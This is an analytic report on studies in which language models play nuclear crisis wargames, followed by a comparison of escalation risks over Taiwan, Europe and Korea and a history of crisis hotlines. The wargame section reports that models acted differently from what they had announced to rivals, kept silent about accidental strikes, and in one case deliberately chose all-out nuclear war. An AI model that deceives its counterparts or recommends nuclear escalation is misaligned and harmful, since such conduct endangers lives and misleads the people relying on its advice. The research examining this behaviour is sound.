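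At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, 60 to 70 percent of its moves went further than it had announced, but it never went beyond threatening cities. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive. Gemini also called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". The briefing may have encouraged this, because it described Beta's leader as unpredictable.

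No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took, in about 7 percent of moves, was to return all forces to their starting positions. Nuclear escalation rarely made a rival back down. When a model escalated to 450 or higher, its rival de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a public warning, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising the action by one to three rungs. Only the model that had made the move was told that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the prompts mentioned the possibility. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, and a real accident could start a spiral in the same way. But the models may have stayed silent only because looking dangerous could be an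 advantage in the game.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

King's College London announced that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games and that 76 percent reached strategic nuclear threats. Both figures match Payne's paper and correspond to 20 and 16 of the 21 games. A game counts toward the first figure if at least one side reached 450 on the ladder at any point, and toward the second if at least one side reached 850. The only game that stayed below 450 appears to be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

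A single move over the threshold was enough for a game to count toward the 95 percent, so the figure does not mean that the models launched nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. It can also include games without a nuclear strike, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a model threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents could also push a milder move over the threshold. Payne does not say how many games included a nuclear strike that a model had deliberately chosen.

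An online forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model went to 450 or higher in at most 11 percent of its actions. The title refers to the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war. Two happened because the program overrode GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Another objection in the post is that accidents could only make an action more severe.

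Some press reports introduced errors. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* said that GPT-5.2 launched tactical strikes in 79 percent of its games, which is Gemini's figure. GPT-5.2 launched them in 64 percent. The article also reported GPT-5.2's two all-out wars without mentioning that both were accidents.

### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, a player gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its rival, so concessions made losing more likely. The rules also weakened the threat of retaliation, which is the main reason for restraint in a real crisis. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. A side that launched it alone could win, whereas a real opponent with a secure second-strike capability would retaliate. Deadlines weakened restraint further because the other side could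 not respond to a strike on the last turn.

Domestic politics was also largely missing. The briefings mentioned nervous allies and possible coups, but no cabinet, parliament or general could object to the model's decision. The two leaders could not talk privately either.

These problems would matter less if people had played the same games. Payne is comparing a game with real crises when he calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. People, too, might have used nuclear weapons often in a game that rewarded them for it and had no real victims.

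Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about people. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the texts they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is uncertain. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows why the models escalate.

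### Asking the same question five times

*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games make it hard to tell which detail caused a decision. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

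Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both are Chinese models, so the developer's country does not explain the difference between them.

The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once could get a nuclear recommendation that the model might not repeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

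Changing which country the models advised affected their choices more than making the situation sound more desperate. The models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and suggested a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the differences may be reasonable, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. However, Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, so the pattern may depend on the questions and the models.

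Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their fixed options also leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to questions about escalation. Across all subjects, the alternatives the models proposed tended to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

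### How much the wording matters

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. The model advises the only side with nuclear weapons on the last turn of a fictional board game. Launching guarantees victory, and the enemy can't retaliate. Nine models each played three versions, in which their side was losing, level or well ahead. They played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

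Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often in Japanese than in English. When its side was well ahead, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1, when its side was well ahead, launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

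A further test with Sonnet suggested that the language the model reasons in matters more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. But with an English prompt and no instruction about how to reason, the rate had been only 40 percent. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English therefore raised the rate almost as much as switching its reasoning to Japanese lowered it.

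Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but he could not inspect the models' training data. His test also provides little evidence about deterrence, because the enemy was defenceless.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's, Touchent's and Jensen's studies. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs under every condition, but chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to the escalation questions in Jensen's benchmark. In Payne's games, counting both sides when it played itself, it reached 450 or higher in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. These figures measure different things, but such large differences for one model must come mostly from the setup.

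Changing the setup can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each change they tried. They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01, which reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions, of which the unchanged game had produced about six across ten runs.

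Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some escalation is easy to prevent, but those results come from one small model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would score very well. Users might not add the calming instruction, since a commander who wants bold options can ask for them just as easily.

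### People facing a rival with AI

People have also played wargames about armed forces that use AI. In RAND's 2020 game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments RAND ran that year with autonomous and AI-assisted vehicles. These covered fights between companies of soldiers, so they provide little evidence about decisions by national leaders.

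CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games played in 2023 by 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The rival's moves followed a script that ended with conventional attacks on the players' early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it.

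The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the final attacks, the players who knew less about the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that "escalating to de-escalate" would prevent a larger war. The players who knew more chose limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out.

With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate difference in perceived nuclear risk. The players also only read about the rival's AI and did not use any themselves. The games therefore show how uncertainty about a rival's AI might affect leaders, but not whether AI advice would make them more aggressive.

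### Would armed forces follow the models?

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already get advice from models. A model's reckless advice would matter in a real crisis only if someone asked for it and officers and leaders accepted it. Neither Payne, Touchent, nor Jensen and colleagues showed officers a model's advice and recorded their responses.

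In the closest study, a West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues found some evidence that future US Army officers judge the benefits and risks of AI better than members of the public of similar age and education. But the task was to identify aircraft, and respondents could look at the picture and disagree with the AI. A recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike would be harder to check.

A model could also influence a decision without anyone following its recommendation. Military planners usually prepare several options for a leader to compare. GLM and DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat in about a fifth of their escalation answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests such threats this often could make them seem normal. A leader who rejects the threat every time might still come to see it as an ordinary option.

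Military software may behave differently from the models in these studies because its developers can give it other instructions, documents and tools, and newer versions of the models may differ too. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to strike depended heavily on the nationality of the civilians who would die, while Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit. Before relying on a system for advice in a real crisis, an armed force would also need to test that exact system, with its own officers deciding whether to accept the recommendations.

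## How do the dangers differ between Taiwan, Europe and Korea?

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 each chose its own targets. In the confrontations over Taiwan, eastern Europe and Korea, a country without nuclear weapons is on the front line, and its forces could fire the shot that puts a nuclear-armed state on alert. Taiwan has missiles that can reach the Chinese mainland. Poland and Romania have shot down Russian drones. South Korea says openly that it would strike North Korea's leaders if the North used nuclear weapons. The United States has defence treaties with Poland, Romania and South Korea, but its treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980, and it no longer has a treaty obligation to fight for the island.

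### Taiwan: drones in the strait, missiles on the mainland

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, describes the stakes for China's leaders as life and death, because a failed invasion could end their careers or worse.

Taiwan and the United States plan to use large numbers of drones against an invasion fleet. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the region, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month while other forces arrived. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 under its Replicator programme but reportedly delivered only hundreds. Taiwan's defence ministry said in 2025 that it wanted to buy nearly 50,000 drones by 2027.

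Drones that sink landing ships do not threaten China's nuclear forces, so this part of the plan involves little entanglement. However, Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, ran a wargame 15 times and found the greatest pressure for nuclear use when the China team's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. A successful drone defence would produce that situation. Since it might also persuade Beijing never to invade, this risk is not a good reason to forgo the drones, but it is a reason to decide in advance how China could stop fighting without its government collapsing.

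Strikes on the mainland raise a different problem, because some of the most useful targets have both conventional and nuclear roles. The best known is the DF-26, a truck-mounted ballistic missile whose range of about 5,000 kilometres puts the American bases on Guam within reach. China has deployed nuclear-capable DF-26s with a brigade in Anhui province, about 700 kilometres from Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

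Crews may be able to change a DF-26 missile's warhead in the field. In *China's DF-26*, Pollack cites a Chinese article that uses the slogan "change the warhead, not the missile" and lists a nuclear warhead and at least three conventional ones. He infers that every launcher and crew may be ready to handle all of them. According to The Washington Times, the US Defense Intelligence Agency calls the swappable warhead unique among China's nuclear-capable systems and says that mixing nuclear and conventional roles "raises the potential for inadvertent escalation".

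An attacker trying to stop conventional DF-26s would almost certainly destroy some nuclear ones as well. Suppose a brigade has 24 launchers, six of them carrying nuclear warheads, and the United States destroys eight without knowing which are which. On average, two of the eight would be nuclear, and the chance of hitting at least one would be about 94 percent. These numbers are invented, but most plausible ones give a similar result.

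A conventional strike could then lead to a nuclear alert in five steps:

1. China fires conventional DF-26s at Guam to keep American aircraft out of the war.
2. The United States attacks the brigade's launchers, bases and communications to stop the missiles.
3. China loses launchers that also have a nuclear role, and Beijing can't tell whether Washington meant to destroy those in particular.
4. China sends nuclear warheads to the surviving launchers and scatters them.
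5. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington raises its own alert level in case China is about to fire.

Published work supports the early steps best. Defense Priorities warns that the American style of warfare, combined with China's mixed missile forces, could lead the United States to hit strategic weapons unintentionally. Taiwan could do the same with its small stock of long-range weapons. Hunter, in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, considers a direct Chinese nuclear strike on Taiwan highly unlikely, but notes that Taiwanese counterstrikes on missile and bomber units would involve dual-use forces.

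Evidence for what happens after an attack on the Chinese mainland comes only from war games. CNAS (2023) ran two exercises in which the China teams threatened nuclear use at the start of the war to keep the United States out, though neither felt a need to carry out the threat early. In one, the China team later used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after American attacks on the mainland. This was more severe than an alert, but it was deliberate retaliation rather than the result of a misreading.

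China also has reasons to stop at step 3. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and losing some DF-26s would leave its intercontinental missiles and submarines untouched. But it would have to consider that a nuclear strike might follow.

Analysts disagree about whether a nuclear war over Taiwan could stay limited. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, concluded from an exercise that leaders could keep nuclear use below a large-scale strategic exchange. It also said that the United States was short of both precision-guided munitions and smaller nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* disputes that the arsenal is too small, because American nuclear superiority did not affect the China teams' calculations in Cancian and Heginbotham's 15 games. Fifteen games are better evidence than one, but in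 both cases the players representing China were guessing how its leaders think. A National Defense University project on China's dual-capable missiles had the same limitation, because it asked 39 American government and outside experts to play a Chinese commander.

### Europe: drones and missiles over NATO territory

Europe has already seen real incidents between a nuclear-armed state and a nuclear alliance. On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian-made drones crossed into Poland 19 times. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, said Polish and NATO air forces had concluded that the incursion was deliberate. Russia's Defence Ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland. Polish forces shot down some of the drones with Dutch, Italian and German help. Gaal (2025), in *Can NATO stop Russian drone incursions?*, puts the number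 shot down at a handful.

The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any ally can do when it feels threatened. On 12 September NATO announced an air-defence mission called Eastern Sentry. A Russian drone entered Romania the next day. Later that month three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, after which Estonia also invoked Article 4.

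A count published by Fortune (2026) lists four Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and 18 in 2025, including some by drones only suspected to be Russian. The jump in 2025 is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that Russia changed its policy. Russia launched several times as many drones at Ukraine in 2025 as in 2024, so more would have strayed even if the same share went off course.

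Some of the intruders are Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming has diverted towards critical infrastructure in the Baltic region, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. On 1 September 2026, during a Ukrainian attack on north-western Russia, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border. One flew towards the city of Narva and turned back, and another crossed into Estonia about half an hour later. Turkish fighter jets on NATO duty took off but did not fire, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*.

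In November, a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed into Poland, returned to Lithuania and then went on to Latvia. NATO pilots found it near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over a built-up area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and a missile that missed came down in northern Lithuania. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) quotes a military official who thought the drone might have come from a Ukrainian attack on Russia. According to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026), Latvia launched an interceptor drone against another intruder on 27 November, but the interceptor returned without identifying where the intruder was from.

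NATO countries have become more willing to shoot down drones that enter their airspace. In Romania, NATO jets began doing so after years of incursions, once Russian drones had killed civilians there. Mcgrath and Ghirda (2026) reported the change in July in *NATO member Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war*. According to Großwald's *Russian Drone and Missile Incursions into NATO Territory* (2026), a running record kept by a small specialist site, NATO has also moved authority to fire from national capitals to its own military chain of command. This makes a response faster but gives politicians less chance to stop one.

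The most serious incident came on 20 November 2026, when three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles landed in south-eastern Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. They injured nobody. The missiles were over Poland for only about three minutes, and two Swedish Gripen fighters tried to intercept them, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland confirms three objects that struck its territory were all Russian missiles* (2026). In Reuters' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026), the Polish defence minister said that one of the three was probably a jet-powered drone, but prosecutors said two days later that it was also a missile.

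That mistake matters because Russia has a nuclear version of the Kh-101, the Kh-102, which looks much the same and flies from the same bombers. Even with reports of what had already crashed, the defence minister could not tell a missile from a drone. Nobody appears to have feared a nuclear attack, probably because Russia had fired hundreds of conventional Kh-101s at Ukraine and these three arrived during another such raid. In a crisis without that background, three unidentified cruise missiles heading into Poland would be much more frightening.

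Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incident a probable provocation. European troops were training about 35 kilometres away for a possible post-war mission to Ukraine, which supports his view. But jamming or a shared fault could also have sent the three missiles off course, and Poland has published no evidence of Russian intent.

Poland also bases its case for shooting sooner on the three minutes. A cruise missile flying at 750 kilometres an hour covers less than 40 kilometres in that time. Engaging it 100 kilometres before the border would give a defender another eight minutes, but NATO forces would be firing over Ukraine, which they have avoided throughout the war. In ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026), Sikorski argues that such a shot would count as self-defence if Ukraine asked for it. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, replied that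 "there is no consensus on this". So far the alliance has held emergency talks and sent a radar plane to watch Polish airspace. Estonia's foreign minister wants firm red lines and warned in ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026) that without them "we will have the next level".

NATO would be slow to go to war collectively because all 32 members have to agree. Article 5 treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, but each government chooses its own response. A clash can spread faster through forces already stationed in other allies' countries. Turkish pilots fly from Estonia and Swedish pilots over Poland, so a Russian missile could kill citizens of a country hundreds of kilometres away. If Poland fired at targets over Ukraine on its own authority and Russia hit the battery in return, the other allies would have to decide whether to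 defend Poland after refusing to join its action. Three of those allies, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. Russia has extended its nuclear protection to Belarus, and its 2024 doctrine lists a critical threat to Belarus as a reason for nuclear use.

### Korea: leaflets over Pyongyang and a law about retaliation

The stakes in Korea are the survival of Kim Jong Un's government and of Seoul, a huge city within range of North Korean artillery. In December 2022, five North Korean drones entered the South, and one flew close to the presidential office. South Korea responded by sending its own drones north.

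On 11 October 2024 North Korea said that South Korean drones had flown over Pyongyang three times that month and dropped propaganda leaflets. It ordered artillery units near the border to be ready to fire and later displayed a crashed drone. South Korea would not say whether the drones were its own. North Korea did not retaliate with force, although it blew up sections of road leading to the South a few days later.

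President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law that December and lost office. In November 2025 special prosecutors charged him over the flights, alleging that he had wanted to provoke the North and use its reaction to justify martial law. Yoon denied it. If the prosecutors are right, he used drones because they were likely to cause a crisis. Most theories of drone restraint leave out this possibility. They are about how a government behaves after losing a drone, and they assume that it would rather avoid a fight.

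A government may not know who is flying drones across its border. When North Korea complained of another drone intrusion in January 2026, South Korean investigators traced the drones to civilians. During a crisis, South Korea would find that hard to prove to North Korea.

North Korea's nuclear law makes flights over its capital more dangerous than they would be elsewhere. The law, adopted in September 2022, gives Kim sole command of the nuclear forces. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided beforehand. It also permits nuclear use when an attack on the leadership, even a conventional one, has begun or seems imminent.

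"Automatically" could mean that a computer launches the missiles, but North Korea has shown no such system, and the wording would also fit orders that officers open if they lose contact with Kim. The provision is probably meant to deter attacks on the leadership, since killing Kim would achieve less if his missiles were launched anyway. South Korea's published plan for "massive punishment and retaliation" includes missile strikes on the North's leaders.

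The law deters only if officers would act on it, but their readiness to act also makes an error more dangerous. A missile crew that loses contact with Pyongyang cannot easily tell a destroyed bunker from a jammed radio or a power cut, and the law does not specify how certain officers must be before they act. A drone over Kim's offices could carry explosives instead of leaflets, and the crew would have only a few minutes to determine which.

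### How the four confrontations compare

Distance sets the shortest warning each side could have. A ballistic missile fired for maximum range *R* takes about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to arrive, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. This ignores air resistance, the earth's curvature and the time the engine burns. Pyongyang and Seoul are about 200 kilometres apart, which gives a flight time of 202 seconds. The formula underestimates flight times over long distances, so the table uses a curved-earth calculation for Guam.

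| Confrontation | Main stakes | Conventional threat to nuclear forces or leaders | Missile flight time | Who may order nuclear use | Direct channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Control of the island; perhaps Communist Party rule | American or Taiwanese strikes on dual-capable missiles | Anhui to Taiwan, 6 minutes; to Guam, 16 | US president; possibly a collective body in China | US-China leaders' and defence lines; Beijing avoids Taiwan's government |
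| Eastern Europe | NATO airspace and the credibility of its promises | Ukrainian strikes on Russian bombers; none by NATO | Kaliningrad to Warsaw, 4 minutes | US, Russian and French presidents; British prime minister | US-Russia lines; NATO's own contacts are thin |
| Korea | Kim's rule; the survival of Seoul | South Korean and American missiles aimed at the leadership | Pyongyang to Seoul, 3 minutes | Kim, with a prepared plan if his command is attacked; US president | A UN Command line; the North stopped answering the South's calls in 2023 |
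| India and Pakistan | Kashmir; each government's standing at home | Indian missiles and drones near nuclear sites | Islamabad to New Delhi, 6 minutes | Civilian-led command authorities in both | A hotline between the armies' operations chiefs |

Missile flight times are very short within all three regions, but the regions differ more in which leaders are within range. An American president in Washington has about half an hour's warning of a Chinese or Russian intercontinental missile, and can wait to see what an attack on Guam or Warsaw turns out to be, but Kim Jong Un could be dead before anyone had identified the missile. North Korea also has a small arsenal, a law that threatens automatic retaliation and almost no contact with the South, so a false alarm is least likely to be corrected in Korea.

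Taiwan has better communication channels and more time, but a war there would probably begin on a scale that the other confrontations might never reach, with both sides attacking missile forces from the first days. Europe has frequent incidents, each very unlikely to lead to nuclear use. If, for illustration, Europe had 18 incidents a year and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to nuclear use, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 5,600. If war over Taiwan had a 1 percent chance of starting each year and a 10 percent chance of turning nuclear, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why counting incidents is a bad way to rank the dangers.

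The evidence is also stronger for some regions than others. India and Pakistan have fired missiles at each other's air bases, and NATO pilots have shot down drones. For Taiwan, the only evidence about what would happen after the first shot comes from wargames and comparisons with other conflicts. Russia's restraint after losing bombers is a weak guide to how China would react to losing DF-26s, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. For Korea, the nearest precedent is a few drones that dropped leaflets on Pyongyang and killed nobody. North Korea's restraint in 2024 is little evidence of how its officers would interpret the 2022 law if a missile hit a command bunker and communications failed.

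## How do nuclear rivals communicate in a crisis, and what goes wrong?

North and South Korea made routine calls twice a day until the North stopped answering in April 2023. India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their armies for decades. They used it on 10 May 2025 to reach the agreement that stopped the fighting, though the first call that morning went unanswered.

### How the fighting stopped in May 2025

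The United States was at first a bystander. On 8 May Vice President Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". By the next evening, new intelligence had alarmed him enough that he called Modi and, according to McClafferty, encouraged India to talk to Pakistan directly. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was already calling both governments. His most important call was probably to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, after the missile strikes on air bases.

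The rest of the day can be reconstructed from McClafferty's timeline and Christopher Clary's Stimson Center study. The officer at each end of the hotline is a Director General of Military Operations (DGMO).

| Indian time, 10 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:30 am | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to Munir |
| 9:15 am | Pakistan's DGMO calls his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, who does not pick up |
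| About 11 am | Indian officials say publicly that India will not escalate if Pakistan does not |
| About 11:30 am | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| Around noon | Pakistan asks again for a hotline call, through its mission in New Delhi |
| 1:15 pm | The two DGMOs speak briefly |
| 3:30 pm | They speak again and agree to cease fire at 5 pm |
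| 5:25 pm | President Trump announces the ceasefire |
| 6 pm | India announces it without mentioning the United States |

India says Ghai missed the call because he was in a meeting. Clary thinks the Indian government was probably still deciding what Ghai should say. The two officers didn't speak until four hours later, although a missile can fly between the two capitals in about six minutes.

The delay shows how much this line depends on political decisions, since a DGMO cannot offer a ceasefire until his political leaders have decided on one. Even when the other side answers, the conversation may not be useful. Ghai said after the fighting that he had tried to explain India's first strikes to his counterpart on 7 May, and that Pakistan had brusquely turned him down and promised a severe response.

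The channel between the two countries' national security advisers was even less useful. Shortly before the fighting, Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser, giving India's adviser a counterpart. Pakistan's foreign minister then said the two advisers were in contact, but the army later said they had not spoken directly.

### Who brokered the ceasefire?

Trump credited the agreement to "a long night of talks mediated by the United States" and later said he had used trade as an inducement. Rubio added that India and Pakistan would discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site. Pakistan thanked Washington. India denied the claims about trade, the broad agenda and the neutral site, and insisted that the two armies had reached the agreement themselves, at Pakistan's request.

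The timing partly supports each account. Pakistan's DGMO made his first call 45 minutes after Washington announced the conversation with Munir, so American pressure probably helped persuade Pakistan to call. There is less evidence that it changed India's position, because India had been saying since 7 May that it would only respond to Pakistani attacks. When Rubio told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop, Jaishankar reportedly replied that any such proposal had to come over the military line. If so, the United States conveyed Pakistan's offer, but the two countries reached the agreement over the hotline.

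Rubio also offered "U.S. assistance in starting constructive talks." Even this bland offer attracted Pakistan, because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without outsiders. Clary suggests that Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Munir as India's idea, which would have made it easier to accept. A go-between who lets each side hear what it wants can stop a war, but the two sides may then discover that they agreed to different things. That may be what happened with the proposal for talks at a neutral site, although Clary also thinks it possible that India and the United States arranged India's denial beforehand.

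American help may not be available in the next crisis between India and Pakistan. In May 2025 the United States took more than two days to get seriously involved, and a faster crisis might be over by then. Trump's repeated claims of credit have also made American help politically harder to accept for an Indian government that tells its voters it needs no mediator. Other governments, including Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, also urged restraint, but Clary found none that was as effective as the United States. According to one Indian journalist close to Modi's government, New Delhi ignored calls from Pakistan's traditional allies on the last morning of the crisis.

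A government that expects Washington to step in before a crisis gets out of control also has less reason to stop escalating early. In a crisis over Taiwan, in Korea or on NATO's border, the United States would itself be a party, and it's hard to think of anyone who could do for Washington and Beijing what Rubio did for India and Pakistan.

### The missile India fired by mistake

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country, after less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. It damaged property but killed nobody, and Pakistan said it carried no warhead.

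India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry then found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them that August. The air force later told a Delhi court that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box, but failed to stop the launcher's commander from acting unsafely. If so, the cause was human error, which better electronics might not have prevented.

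India did not notify Pakistan that evening. On 10 March, Pakistan's military announced the missile's route, which its radars had tracked from the Indian town of Sirsa. India admitted the accident the next day. The two armies had a hotline for reporting such accidents, and Pakistani officials asked why India had not told them immediately.

So the circumstances contained the accident, rather than good communication. The two armies were observing a ceasefire in Kashmir, no crisis was under way, and the single unarmed missile had hit nothing of military value. Even so, Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, and held off because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong. McClafferty argues that a similar failure in May 2025 could have looked like a deliberate attack and brought immediate retaliation. India was firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani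 air bases on the night of 9 May, so a stray one would have looked like part of the attack.

A prompt call would have helped less than one might hope, because an attacker can also call and claim an accident. Suppose a government under fire thinks a lone missile is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose too that governments call after 80 percent of real accidents, and that attackers falsely claim an accident 40 percent of the time. A call would then raise the probability of an accident from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

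- If the call comes, the chance of an accident rises from 50 to 67 percent (0.8 / 1.2).
- If no call comes, it falls to 25 percent (0.2 / 0.8).
- If the caller also does something the other side can check, such as pulling missile launchers back to their garages, and honest callers always do this while only one liar in ten does, it rises to 95 percent (0.8 / 0.84).

The figures are invented, but they show why silence on a hotline can be worse than having no hotline. If nobody could have called, the lack of a call would prove nothing. The figures also show that a message is much more convincing when the other side's radars or satellites can confirm it.

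### Washington and Moscow

The oldest of these lines between nuclear rivals connects Washington and Moscow, which agreed to set it up in June 1963 after the slow exchanges of the Cuban missile crisis. The original line was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Written messages give leaders time to choose their words, leave a record, and avoid the errors of an interpreter working live under stress. The link has since moved to satellites and secure computers, and operators exchange test messages around the clock.

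The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. The Soviet Union had ships nearby and might have thought the Americans were joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were for. Soviet forces could check this message by watching where the aircraft went.

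Armed forces also keep lower-level lines for avoiding clashes. In Syria, American and Russian officers spoke regularly to keep their aircraft apart. In February 2018, a pro-government force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on a base housing American troops. American officers called the Russians, who said the force was not theirs. The Americans then bombed it, killing an unknown number of Russians. The line worked, but the Russians' answer was misleading. That answer may also have prevented escalation, because Moscow had disowned the men and could hardly retaliate for their deaths.

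Washington and Moscow opened another military line in March 2022 to keep the war in Ukraine from spreading to NATO. In November 2024, the week Russia published its new nuclear doctrine, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the presidents had a secure line but were not using it. The two countries' presidents have spoken since, including after Operation Spiderweb.

### Washington and Beijing

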